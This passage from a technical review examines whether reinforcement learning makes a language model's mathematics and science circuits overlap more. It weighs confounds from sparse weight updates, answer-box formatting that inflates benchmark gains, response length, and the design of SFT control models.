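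| What differed between the runs | Overlap in each direction | Chance values | Jaccard index | Chance index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 60.5%, 60.6% | 36.7%, 36.7% | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Data (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 26.7%, 67.1% | 14.6%, 36.7% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Seed, data and algorithm (Mukherjee and colleagues) | 59.1%, 33.2% | 23.0%, 12.9% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| RLVR or distillation (Yu and colleagues) | 51.8%, 67.5% | 17.0%, 22.1% | 0.41 | 0.11 |
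| Teacher in distillation (Yu and colleagues) | 78.5%, 44.1% | 30.2%, 17.0% | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Data in distillation (Yu and colleagues) | 71.9%, 72.3% | 30.0%, 30.2% | 0.56 | 0.18 |

The Jaccard values follow from the published percentages and make the rows easier to compare. A one-sided percentage can be high just because one of the two runs changed many weights. In the data comparison, for example, 67.1% corresponds to a Jaccard index of only 0.24.

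The comparison between RLVR and distillation shows that training can produce changes in these places without a reward for correct answers. It doesn't show that overlap arises without shared reasoning, because the student was trained to imitate the RLVR model and may well have learnt similar things. The comparison between general preference data and mathematics data is better evidence on this point, since those two runs had less to learn in common.

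### Why the changes land in the same places

Number formats explain part of the overlap. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost to rounding. A weight of 0.05 has to move by about 0.0002 before its stored value changes, but a weight of 0.001 only has to move by about 0.000004. Reinforcement learning typically uses a low learning rate, so many updates are too small to change the stored values of large weights. Two runs that learn different things can therefore both appear to change mostly small weights.

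In Yu and colleagues' figures for a typical weight matrix, about 30% of the weights that RLVR changed and 37% of those that distillation changed were among the 10% closest to zero. Treating those weights as a separate group when calculating chance raises the expected overlaps from 17.0% and 22.1% to roughly 27% and 35%. The observed overlaps are still much higher, but the usual baseline makes them look more surprising than they are. Dividing the weights more finely by size might explain more of the overlap.

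The threshold for counting a weight as changed also matters. In one model in Mukherjee and colleagues' study, 96.0% of the weights were unchanged with their usual tolerance of 0.00001, but only 71.8% with a tolerance a thousand times smaller. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises such fixed tolerances because the spacing between bfloat16 numbers depends on their size. It counted a weight as changed only if its stored value was different, and the changed weights still overlapped more than expected by chance. Across five RLVR runs on mathematics, code or mixed data, all from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average Jaccard index in the weight matrices of one layer was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

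Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't fully explain the overlap, because the training software keeps its running totals at higher precision. They attribute the rest to the structure of the pretrained weights, which makes some weights easier to change without disturbing the model much. To test this, they rotated some of the weights in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged, and the overlap disappeared. The overlap must therefore have depended on how the weights were arranged, not just on what the model was computing or learning.

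### The same gain from different weights

Two runs can also achieve the same improvement without changing the same weights. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) allowed RLVR to change only a random 1% of a model's weights. They repeated this with 20 random selections, any two of which had an overlap index of about 0.005. Nearly all of these runs matched or exceeded ordinary training on two mathematics tests and a name-sorting task. However, the models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and some runs with few trainable weights collapsed during training.

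Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice of weights matters somewhat. When they repeated distillation but changed only the weights that a full run had changed, average accuracy on two competition mathematics tests peaked at 35.1%, compared with 35.5% for full training. A random selection of the same size reached 32.9%. Part of this gap may come from the learning rate. Yu and colleagues kept the original settings, whereas Adewuyi and colleagues used a learning rate a hundred times higher for their 1% selections than for full training.

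Lists of changed weights also ignore the direction of the changes. If one run raises a weight and another lowers it, the Jaccard index still counts a match. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared the direction of the updates layer by layer and found that different RL models didn't converge on common main directions the way SFT models did. Two RL runs can therefore change many of the same weights but in different directions.

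The direction of the weight changes seems to matter a lot for what the model can do. Yu and colleagues broke each matrix of weight changes from distillation into patterns, kept only the strongest 1% of them, and rescaled the result to match the size of the original changes. The reconstructed model scored 41.5% on AIME24, a set of competition problems, compared with 39.4% for the fully trained model and 29.2% for the starting model. Such a reconstruction generally alters nearly every weight in a matrix by a small amount, so it reproduced the gain without matching the sparse set of changed weights.

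## How much of the change after reinforcement learning is answer format and length

Researchers can use the text a model writes to measure how much its answer format and response length changed in training. They can't get this information from overlapping circuits or overlapping weight changes.

### Scoring the same responses twice

Most tests of reasoning models, like RLVR itself, use a program called an answer extractor to find the final answer in each response. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) saved responses from models before and after RLVR and scored each response in two ways. One score came from extractors copied from public code, most of which look first for a LaTeX box, and the other came from a single fixed extractor that also accepts answers stated in the text, such as "the answer is B". An extractor that reads only boxes measures strict accuracy, while the fixed extractor comes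 closer to measuring lenient accuracy, which counts a correct answer however the model writes it.

Lyu calls the gain that disappears under the fixed extractor the format gain, and its fraction of the reported gain the format share:

format share = (reported gain − gain under the fixed extractor) / reported gain

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B and an RL-trained version of it answered 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, the harder set of ARC science questions. The trained version came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models trained on mathematics. Asked for a runner's average speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers marks only the trained model correct. Across all 500 questions, the trained model's gain was 30.6 points with this extractor and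 9.8 points with a corrected extractor that also accepts unboxed answers. Answer format therefore accounts for (30.6 − 9.8)/30.6, or 68%, of the larger gain.

Even a gain of 9.8 points is probably an overestimate. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's responses and 7 of the trained model's, and counted them all as wrong. In 43 of the 56, another public extractor found the correct answer, usually because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. With that extractor, the gain was only 1.0 point. When Lyu had language models extract the answers from the responses to 80 of the questions, the base and trained models both scored 90%.

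Lyu then pooled 46 comparisons of this kind, covering four pairs of 7B models from the SimpleRL releases, two prompts and three multiple-choice tests (ARC-Challenge and two broad exams of academic knowledge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro). The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors but 4.0 with the fixed extractor. The pooled format share was 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%). As a check, language models read 2,720 of the responses without being given the correct answers or the names of the models that wrote them. Based on their readings, the share was 77% (interval 70% to 85%), but no person has checked those readings.

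The 82% figure depends on which comparisons are included and how answers are extracted. It covers only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, and including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowers it to 75%. The share was 85% and 83% for the two extractors that look only for a boxed answer, but 56% for the one that also picks out letters from the text. These numbers aren't estimates for any published result, because Lyu wrote the prompts and used the box-reading extractors on tests that the extractors' own repositories don't apply them to. The SimpleRL-Zoo developers' evaluation used code that also reads letters in the text.

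The format share can be low even when the model's answers barely improved. In a pilot with a different prompt, the share for one pair on MMLU was 31%, compared with 86% and 88% under the two main prompts. The base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses, and the trained model gave none in 24%. Among readable answers, accuracy was 55.8% before training and 56.7% after, so most of the gain outside the format share came from stating an answer more often.

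### Which answers moved into the box

Among the multiple-choice responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6% of the base models' responses contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. On the mathematics benchmarks MATH500 and GSM8K, the rate was 96% to 97% both before and after training, so the average gain was nearly the same with the box-only extractor (about 9.7 points) as with the fixed extractor (about 9.6 points). The mathematics gain came from better answers, while most of the multiple-choice gain came from the models putting their answers in a box more often.

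Training on mathematics changed multiple-choice answers to a format that mathematics answers already had. This made the two domains more alike even though only one of them changed, which could easily affect a comparison of circuits.

In a long response, the answer box itself should have little effect on the result unless the researcher scores only the final answer. It could still change which questions enter the comparison. On ARC-Challenge, if a researcher kept only answers that a box-reading program marked correct, the trained model would have 153 more questions than the base model. The fixed extractor found only 49 more correct answers for the trained model, so about two-thirds of the increase would come from format.

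Not every model shows this pattern. Lyu also tested Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with DAPO, a different reinforcement learning recipe. Across nine comparisons, the format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%.

| Multiple-choice responses | Four 7B pairs | 32B pair |
|---|---|---|
| Base model uses a box when the question asks for one | 42.2% | 99.2% |
| Trained model uses a box when the question doesn't ask | 54.8% | 14.8% |
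| Format share | 82% | 2% |

The 32B base model already used a box when asked, and its trained version rarely used one unasked, so little format change could be counted as a gain. The contrast in the middle row is partly confounded because the default system message for two of the 7B pairs also requests a box. The 32B pair differs from the others in size, training recipe and developer, and one pair isn't enough to tell which of these matters.

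In a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed extractor gave a misleading result. It found an answer in 90% of the base model's ARC-Challenge responses but only 68% of the trained model's, because training had moved answers away from the places it checks. Measured accuracy on 100 ARC-Challenge and MMLU questions fell by 19 points after training, but among responses where the extractor found an answer, the trained model was slightly more accurate, at 75.5% compared with 73.8%.

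### What a reward for format alone achieves

Another way to estimate the role of format is to reward only format. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO. Some runs rewarded correct answers, and others used a format-only reward, which gave 1 for any properly written mathematical answer, right or wrong.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose almost identically under the format-only and correctness rewards for about 15 steps. Xin and colleagues credit this phase with roughly 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run had barely improved further after 100 steps. The table gives the average final accuracy on three mathematics tests, and its last column shows the format-only reward's gain as a share of the correctness reward's gain.

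| Base model | Before | Format-only reward | Correctness reward | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

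Differences of a point or two mean little here, because one of the tests has only 30 problems, so each problem moves the average by 1.1 points. Still, the format-only reward clearly fell short on the Llama and Mistral models.

The last column does not measure how much of the change is due to format alone, because a format-only reward can change more than format. Responses became shorter over the first 30 steps under every reward, so the models may also have learnt to stop before they rambled or ran out of space.

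In a separate test on MATH500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a format-only reward raised the share of properly formatted responses from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. Training with the correctness reward raised formatting to 95.0% and accuracy to 74.0%. If every correct answer was also properly formatted, accuracy among properly formatted responses was 71% before training, 73% after the format-only run and 78% after the correctness run. On that assumption, the format-only reward helped mostly by increasing the share of properly formatted responses, while the correctness reward also improved the answers.

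Rewarding a model without checking its answers can apparently teach it something besides format. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for being more certain of each token they wrote. Across six models and five tests, this confidence reward did better than a format-only reward in 25 of 30 cases. Its largest lead was on AIME24, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 27.0% with the confidence reward and 15.6% with the format-only one.

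Prabhudesai and colleagues conclude that the confidence reward improved reasoning, but most of the models trained on their test questions, though without the answers. Only GSM8K had separate training questions. On GSM8K, the confidence reward gave the best score for three of the six models, and it led by more than one point only for Mistral.

The format-only reward also had a much smaller effect in these experiments. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76.2% to 77.4% on MATH500, whereas Xin and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-Math-7B rise from 50.8% to 72.6%. The Instruct models had already been trained to follow instructions, so they probably had little left to learn about layout. The 32B pair fits this explanation, since its base model already boxed its answers when asked.

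When Prabhudesai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct random rewards of 0 or 1, its scores on all five tests ended within 0.4 points of its scores with the format-only reward. The model's small gains in the format-only run therefore may not have come from the format reward at all.

### Whether responses get longer

Response length changes less uniformly than it might seem from studies of mathematics alone. In *Ring-Zero*, responses grew even on easy questions, and raising the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 nearly doubled the average response length but barely improved the reward.

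Part of the growth in response length came from how the researchers calculated the training loss. In the first stage of training, *Ring-Zero* summed the loss over all tokens, so a correct response of 8,000 tokens contributed eight times as many terms to the update as one of 1,000. Dividing each response's loss by its length kept response length flat. How much responses grow can therefore depend on the loss calculation as well as on the problems.

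Some of the extra length is useful, however. The final *Ring-Zero* model used an average of 2,353 tokens in its low-effort mode and 20,817 in its high-effort mode. Its score on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition rose from 68.8% in the low-effort mode to 91.4% in the high-effort mode.

*Ring-Zero* covers only mathematics. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* trained separate models on six domains, with 3,000 examples from each. Responses grew in mathematics and science, shrank in code, logic and questions about tables, and hardly changed in simulation, where the model predicts what a program will do. When a single model was trained on all six domains together, its logic responses first grew and then shrank.

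Responses in both mathematics and science, the pair in the original question, therefore grew longer after training, and any rise in overlap between the two domains could coincide with that growth. These results don't show whether training on mathematics alone lengthens science responses, because each single-domain run included measurements only for its training domain.

The answer format also varied across tasks in that study, with some requiring a box and others a special tag or a block of JSON. A model can therefore be trained on many domains without a shared answer format.

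Reinforcement learning can shorten responses even in mathematics. In Xin and colleagues' experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, responses got shorter under both the correctness reward and the format-only reward. Adding a bonus for moderate length reversed the decline after about 30 steps and raised the final average score from 51.6% to 56.8%, although solving two more AIME problems accounts for a little under half of that gain.

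Small changes to the reward can greatly change response length. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, meaning the most numbers that can be picked in order with each larger than the last. When they rewarded only the correct count, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave just the answer. When they reserved 10% of the reward for format, including thinking tags, its responses stayed close to their original length.

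The model trained with an answer-only reward and the one trained with a format bonus both became better at giving the right count, judged by the most common answer among 256 responses, but they seldom identified the right numbers. Simple properties of the list, such as its range and how often it rises, predicted the counts from both models, with an R² of 0.74 for the answer-only model and 0.87 for the format-bonus model, compared with about zero for the base model. Both trained models may therefore have relied on similar shortcuts. A researcher who computed circuits from their full responses would still be comparing a few words with a long written solution. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the format-bonus run also had a higher token limit (7,680 instead of 2,048).

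The other puzzle was to find the largest set of activities that don't overlap in time. The standard method begins by sorting the activities by finishing time, and trained models often opened with what looked like a sorted list. Alam and Rastogi could extract such a list from over 84% of the trained models' responses, compared with 40% of the base model's. In the models they rewarded for finding the right schedule, only about 2% of the lists were in exactly the right order. Yet the schedule these models gave most often was correct for over 70% of the problems. A step that looks like reasoning may therefore be formatting that contributes little to the answer.

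### What a circuit study should record

Reinforcement learning changes answer format and length a great deal in some models and hardly at all in others, so researchers can't rely on another study's estimate of the change. They need to measure format and length separately for each domain, before and after training, on the same responses they use to find circuits.

**Boxing rate** is the proportion of responses with a boxed answer. Researchers should record it under the exact prompt used in the circuit analysis, because asking for a box can change the rate considerably. If the rate stays the same in both domains, the box is unlikely to explain a rise in overlap. The rate does not cover thinking tags or step breaks, which need their own counts.

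Reports of response length should give the average, the spread, and the proportion of responses that hit the token limit. A response cut off by the limit has no final answer and usually no box. When Lyu excluded questions on which either model hit the limit, the gap between the two models' boxing rates widened, from 26.6% versus 58.3% to 34.7% versus 81.9%.

**Strict and lenient accuracy** should come from the same saved responses, as should the proportion of responses in which each extractor found an answer. If strict accuracy rises much more than lenient accuracy, strict grading may have changed which questions enter the comparison. If the lenient extractor finds answers much more often for one model than the other, as in the Llama pilot, its accuracy figures aren't reliable either, and someone should read a sample of the responses.

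These records can also help researchers choose which models to study. If formatting accounts for little of the score gain, as in the 32B pair, a rise in overlap would be harder to attribute to the answer box. Researchers would still have to check that response length and other parts of the layout had stayed the same.

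## Comparing released models on responses of equal length

If training changed the length of a model's responses, researchers can control for this by comparing only responses of similar length. Zhang and colleagues did this when they studied attribution scores before and after further training.

### How the matching works

Zhang and colleagues compared four pairs of published models, each with about 7 billion parameters. In three pairs, the second model had gone through online reinforcement learning, which trains a model on responses it has just generated. The DeepSeek-Math pair used GRPO, and the Mistral pair used PPO with a reward for each reasoning step. The Distilled-Qwen pair started from a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and used GRPO on mathematics and code. The fourth pair, Qwen2.5, used DPO, which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses. All four starting models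 had been through SFT, so the layout of their responses was probably already settled.

Both models in a pair answered questions from three mathematics tests: MATH, GSM8K and College Math. Zhang and colleagues kept the questions that both models answered correctly and calculated the average response length, T̄, over both models. They then dropped any question for which either response was shorter than 0.5 T̄ or longer than 1.5 T̄. They also compared the two lengths, T₁ and T₂, and kept a question only if

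|T₁ − T₂| / ((T₁ + T₂)/2) < 0.5

They drew 100 of the remaining questions at random for each setting and cut every response to the same number of tokens (3%, 10%, 30% or 50% of T̄). They then ran each model on its own shortened responses and used its loss on that text to score every connection between its attention layers and MLP blocks.

The cap on the length difference is fairly loose, since one response can be up to two-thirds longer than the other. A pair of 300 and 499 tokens passes, for example. The cut does more to equalise the comparison, because every response then contributes the same number of tokens. No response ends before the cut, since even the shortest ones allowed are half the average length.

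The same number of tokens can cover different parts of two solutions. Scoring only the first 200 tokens covers 83% of a 240-token response but 51% of a 396-token one. One model may be finishing its calculation by then while the other is still in the middle.

### What changed in the matched responses

Zhang and colleagues' main measure is the average absolute score over all connections. They call it activation intensity, though it depends on gradients as well as activations. The table gives it in thousandths, for responses cut off at 10% of the average length.

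| Pair | Training | MATH | College Math | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 1.10 to 1.31 (+19%) | 1.24 to 1.21 (−2%) | 1.43 to 1.50 (+5%) |
| Mistral | PPO | 0.68 to 0.77 (+14%) | 0.82 to 0.91 (+10%) | 0.59 to 0.66 (+12%) |
| Distilled-Qwen | GRPO | 0.45 to 0.56 (+24%) | 0.52 to 0.58 (+12%) | 0.67 to 0.77 (+15%) |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 0.70 to 0.69 (−1%) | 0.81 to 0.81 (0%) | 1.13 to 1.13 (0%) |

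Across all tests and cut-offs, intensity rose in 26 of the 30 comparisons for online reinforcement learning. The four exceptions all come from DeepSeek-Math, at three of its four cut-offs on College Math and the shortest one on GSM8K. With DPO, intensity rose in only 3 of 11 comparisons and never changed by more than 5%. Zhang and colleagues give no error bars for these averages, so the smallest differences may be noise.

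A few very strong connections also dominated the scores less after online training. Kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values stand out from the rest, fell from 357 to 223 for DeepSeek-Math on MATH at the 10% cut-off. But it fell in every DPO comparison too, so this change isn't specific to online reinforcement learning.

Higher intensity doesn't consistently accompany higher accuracy in mathematics. DPO raised the Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on MATH from 75.7% to 82.6% with no clear rise in intensity, while GRPO raised DeepSeek-Math's from 46.2% to 52.6%. DeepSeek-Math also improved on College Math, where its intensity mostly fell. However, the intensity figures cover only questions that both models in a pair solved, while the accuracy figures cover whole tests.

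Zhang and colleagues tried to show that the internal changes cause the improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K at two sampling temperatures, which control how random its responses are. At the lower temperature, intensity peaked higher and accuracy reached 51.2%, while at the higher temperature accuracy stalled around 36.5%. But temperature affects everything the model learns, so this doesn't isolate intensity as the cause. They also limited responses to 200 tokens, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish within that limit.

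They correlated the connection scores for different mathematics problems and found that the patterns were less alike after training. This is their closest result to a measurement of circuit overlap, and it is evidence against convergence. It does not show whether mathematics and science came to share more of a circuit, because they tested no science questions, and they acknowledge that their results cover only mathematics.

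### What equal length leaves uncontrolled

Zhang and colleagues scored each model on text it wrote itself, so the matched sections have the same number of tokens but can differ in wording, template and token type. For example, the trained model might use its first 50 tokens for numbered steps while the earlier model restates the question. The share of format tokens would then differ, which would shift the scores according to the mixing formula.

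Their use of plain EAP adds another uncertainty. It can give important components low scores where gradients are flat, as *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) also notes, so training could raise a component's score by moving it out of a flat region without making it more important.

The shortest cut-offs may capture little more than how responses begin. If responses average 300 tokens, the 3% cut-off keeps 9. At the 3% cut-off, the Mistral pair's intensity on MATH nearly quadrupled, but at the 10% cut-off it rose only 14%. A few stock opening words could easily produce that jump. The 30% and 50% cut-offs didn't fit in GPU memory for the Distilled-Qwen pair, so the results for the model trained to imitate long reasoning cover only the first tenth of an average response.

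The opening of a response also affects how long the rest is. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, studied three models that had learnt to imitate DeepSeek-R1, including the starting model of the Distilled-Qwen pair. Responses that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were usually much longer than those that began with "First" or "To". To test whether the first word itself mattered, they took long responses, replaced only that word, kept the next 199 tokens and let the model continue. For the 7B Qwen model on GSM8K, changing the opening word to "First" cut the average remaining reasoning from 1,019 tokens to 347, while accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.5%.

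That first word apparently continues to influence later tokens. Liu and colleagues identified the positions where changing the word most altered the model's next-token predictions, then blocked attention from those positions to the word. This reduced the length gap between "First" and "Okay" responses by 51% to 96%. Cutting two responses at 200 tokens therefore doesn't remove the influences that would have made one longer.

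### Why matching can remove a real effect

A more basic problem is that response length is partly a result of the training. Statisticians warn against selecting cases by a variable that the treatment has changed, because this can hide part of the treatment's effect or create a false one.

A hypothetical model writes 200 tokens for each of 100 problems before training. After training, it writes 220 tokens for each of the 60 routine problems and 600 for each of the 40 hard ones, because it now checks its work. Zhang and colleagues' rules would keep all the routine problems and drop all the hard ones, so the comparison would show almost no change, even though the model now handles 40% of the problems differently. If mathematics and science share the checking mechanism, matching responses by length would remove the effect the researcher was looking for.

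Real responses vary more than this, so some hard problems would remain in the comparison. These would tend to be problems on which the earlier model wrote an unusually long response or the trained model an unusually short one. Such responses may not be typical of the model that wrote them, because the earlier model may have rambled and the trained model may have skipped its usual check.

If overlap rises as much in the length-matched responses as in the full set, longer responses are probably not the main reason for the rise. If the rise disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because length may have created a false similarity or may have been how a real improvement in reasoning took effect.

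Requiring correct answers from both models narrows the sample further. For DeepSeek-Math on MATH, at most 46.2% of the questions can qualify.

Strict matching can also leave very little data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) studied whether the small model Qwen3-0.6B represents reasoning problems differently from questions that test factual recall. The first version compared mathematics problems from MATH500 with factual questions from PopQA. The mathematics problems were usually longer, so prompt length alone identified the type of question with about 96.5% accuracy. When Nabi paired problems and questions of nearly equal length, only 20 examples remained.

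Nabi then added GSM8K and TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, which gave 97,477 examples after removing duplicates. Matching them within length bands 10 tokens wide left 400, half of each type. Length alone now predicted the type with 64.75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier using only the prompt's words reached 96%, and one using the model's activations reached 99.75%. Matching had weakened the length signal but left large differences in vocabulary. Nabi matched prompt lengths, but response lengths before and after training could be just as hard to match if they barely overlap.

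### Length information in the activations

Cutting responses to the same length doesn't remove information about their full length from the model's activations. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learnt to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They compared activations at the breaks between reasoning steps in responses under 1,000 tokens with those in responses over 8,000. The features most active in short responses and those most active in long ones were hard to separate in the early layers, but formed two fairly distinct clusters in the middle and later layers.

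The contrast is between extremes of length, and hard problems probably produced most of the very long responses, so the clusters may partly reflect problem difficulty. Length is also hard to separate from behaviour. In one worked example, strengthening a direction associated with rechecking earlier steps lengthened the response, and weakening it shortened the response.

Other studies have predicted length from activations. *LARFT* (2026) predicted the final length of Qwen2.5-7B's responses from the model's activations at the first generated token, and the signal appeared in the deeper layers. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) estimated how far through its reasoning a model was, though less reliably for long responses. *How Much is Left?* (2026) predicted the number of tokens remaining with a single linear layer, but cautions that the model itself may not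 use this information.

If a model does use this information, some components may help it pace its responses in any subject. These components could appear in both the mathematics and science circuits, even in a comparison of only the first 200 tokens. Pacing may or may not count as reasoning, but it isn't what most people mean by a shared way of solving problems.

### Alternatives to selecting by length

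**Truncating** responses without matching their full lengths avoids some of the selection. A researcher can score the first 200 tokens of every response that has at least 200. This keeps problems on which the trained model writes far more than before, but leaves the extra reasoning unscored. Scoring several sections, including one near the end, would cover more of the response.

**Padding** adds filler to the shorter response until the lengths match, but the responses still contain different amounts of information. If the loss includes the filler, the scores partly reflect how the model predicts filler. If the loss leaves it out, the shorter response still has fewer useful tokens, so its scores are noisier. Filler placed before or inside the response also adds text to the model's context that the model would never have written.

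**Regression** keeps all the responses, estimates how scores change with length, and subtracts the estimated effect. It works best when the two models' response lengths overlap. If one model writes 200 to 400 tokens and the other 1,000 to 2,000, the result depends on an assumption about how scores change with length across the gap. If better reasoning affects scores by making responses longer, regression subtracts that effect too. A set of responses gives only one Jaccard index, so the researcher would have to group responses by length and compute an index for each group before applying regression.

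The researcher can remove differences in length, wording and token type by giving both models the same finished responses and computing their circuits from those. For example, the overlap between the mathematics and science circuits might be 0.40 when the earlier model processes its own responses and 0.55 when the trained model processes its own. If the earlier model reaches 0.53 on the trained model's responses, most of the rise comes from the text. If it reaches only 0.42, most of the rise depends on changes inside the model. The researcher can check the result by also running the trained model on the earlier model's responses.

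A token can carry different weight in the two models even when the text is identical. A thinking tag that only the trained model predicts with near certainty will count for much more in the earlier model's plain EAP scores. Leaving format tokens out of the loss would reduce this difference.

Nabi's study shows that two models' activations can differ even when the text is the same. Nabi gave the same 400 prompts to Qwen3-0.6B and a published GRPO-trained version of it. The average cosine distance between their activations (0 when two activations point the same way) grew from 0.01 in the first layer to 0.51 in the last. A classifier fitted to the trained model could still distinguish reasoning from recall with 99.5% accuracy. Training may have changed how the model represents much the same information, so the distance doesn't show that it reasons differently.

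Comparing the models on identical text also tests how they process a solution rather than what they would write. The earlier model might process a check the same way as the trained model but almost never write one unprompted. The circuit would then look unchanged, even though training had made the model use it much more often.

**Training under a length penalty** controls length while the model is learning. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained several versions of the same starting models with different penalties. One of their methods, called ALP, uses the reward

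R = C − β × length × max(a, 1/G)

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, β sets the strength of the penalty, a is the model's current accuracy on that problem, and G is the number of responses sampled for it. With β at 0.00005, a 4,000-token response loses 0.15 on a problem the model solves 75% of the time, but only 0.05 on one it solves 25% of the time. In a study of two domains, this could shorten responses more in the easier domain and so create a new difference between them.

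The penalty also changes the model's accuracy. On AIME 2024, the best ALP version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%. Nohara and colleagues also found that longer responses made the model's most common answer correct more often, but in many settings its individual answers differed from that answer more often. Two versions that differ in average length therefore probably differ in other ways that could affect their circuits.

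Nohara and colleagues also tried to control length with GFPO, which trains only on the shorter responses in each group, but responses still became longer. They suspect that the model never learnt to avoid long wrong responses because these were left out of training.

When the control works, researchers can use a penalised run to test whether the overlap rises without longer responses, which they can't test by matching released models on length. If the run's responses stay near their original length in both domains and the overlap still rises, the rise didn't require longer responses. If the overlap stays flat, the penalty may have prevented useful reasoning as well as extra text. The penalised model can still learn to use the same tags and answer box in every domain, so researchers need a separate control for format.

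## Training control models from the same base

A researcher can control for format by training a second model from the same base and changing only one part of the training. The control is usually trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because SFT lets the researcher choose the exact text the model learns from. The conclusions a researcher can draw from the comparison depend on who wrote that text.

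### What an SFT control holds fixed

Control models are often trained on solutions from a stronger teacher model. Unlike the RLVR model, such a control receives no reward and learns from another model's responses instead of its own. The teacher also usually has its own typical response length, layout and stock phrases. If circuits for mathematics and science overlap more in the RLVR model than in this control, any of these differences could be the reason.

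A closer control is the base model after SFT on the RLVR model's correct responses. If the SFT works, the control writes in nearly the same format and at about the same length as the RLVR model. The SFT also probably changes few weights, as RLVR does, because Mukherjee and colleagues found sparse changes when SFT used text close to the output of the model being trained. But the control learns the RLVR model's reasoning as well as its format, because the responses contain both.

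Suppose the overlap index between mathematics and science is 0.40 in the base model, 0.55 in the RLVR model and 0.54 in this control. The reward was then unnecessary for the rise, since copying the text had nearly the same effect. The overlap might still reflect more than format, because the control may have learnt the same reasoning. A control result of 0.42 would be more informative because, if the control matched the RLVR model's format and length, those alone couldn't explain the RLVR model's rise.

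To separate format from reasoning, a control model needs training text that has the new format without the new reasoning. A researcher could collect the base model's own responses, use a program to put them into the trained model's format, and fine-tune the base model on them. Wrong responses should stay in the set, because keeping only correct ones would also train the model for accuracy. A program can add tags, number the steps and box the answer, but it can't easily lengthen a response with sensible checks, so this method controls for format but not length. The format-only reward that Xin and colleagues used is the closest equivalent within reinforcement learning.

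| Text the control learns from | What it has in common with the RLVR run | What an equal rise in overlap would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's solutions | Base model and problems | Learning to write worked solutions is enough |
| RLVR model's correct responses | Also format, length and reasoning | The text is enough without the reward |
| Base model's responses in the new format | Base model, problems and format | The format is enough |

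None of the studies below trained the controls in the last two rows.

### How much the teacher's style matters

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One run used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. Two others used SFT on correct solutions from Qwen3-32B, one on solutions with a long thinking section and the other on solutions without it.

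Huan and colleagues measured internal change by giving the models the same queries before and after training. They reduced the activations in each layer to two main directions and measured how far the average position moved.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT, thinking mode | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
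| SFT, non-thinking mode | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves the base model's representations better than SFT does. On reasoning tasks, the RL model moved only about half as far from the base model as the closer SFT model did. On non-reasoning tasks, however, it moved almost as far as the SFT model trained on thinking-mode solutions. The two SFT models shared a base model, teacher and training method, yet one moved three times as far as the other on these tasks. The style of the teacher's text therefore mattered more there than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning.

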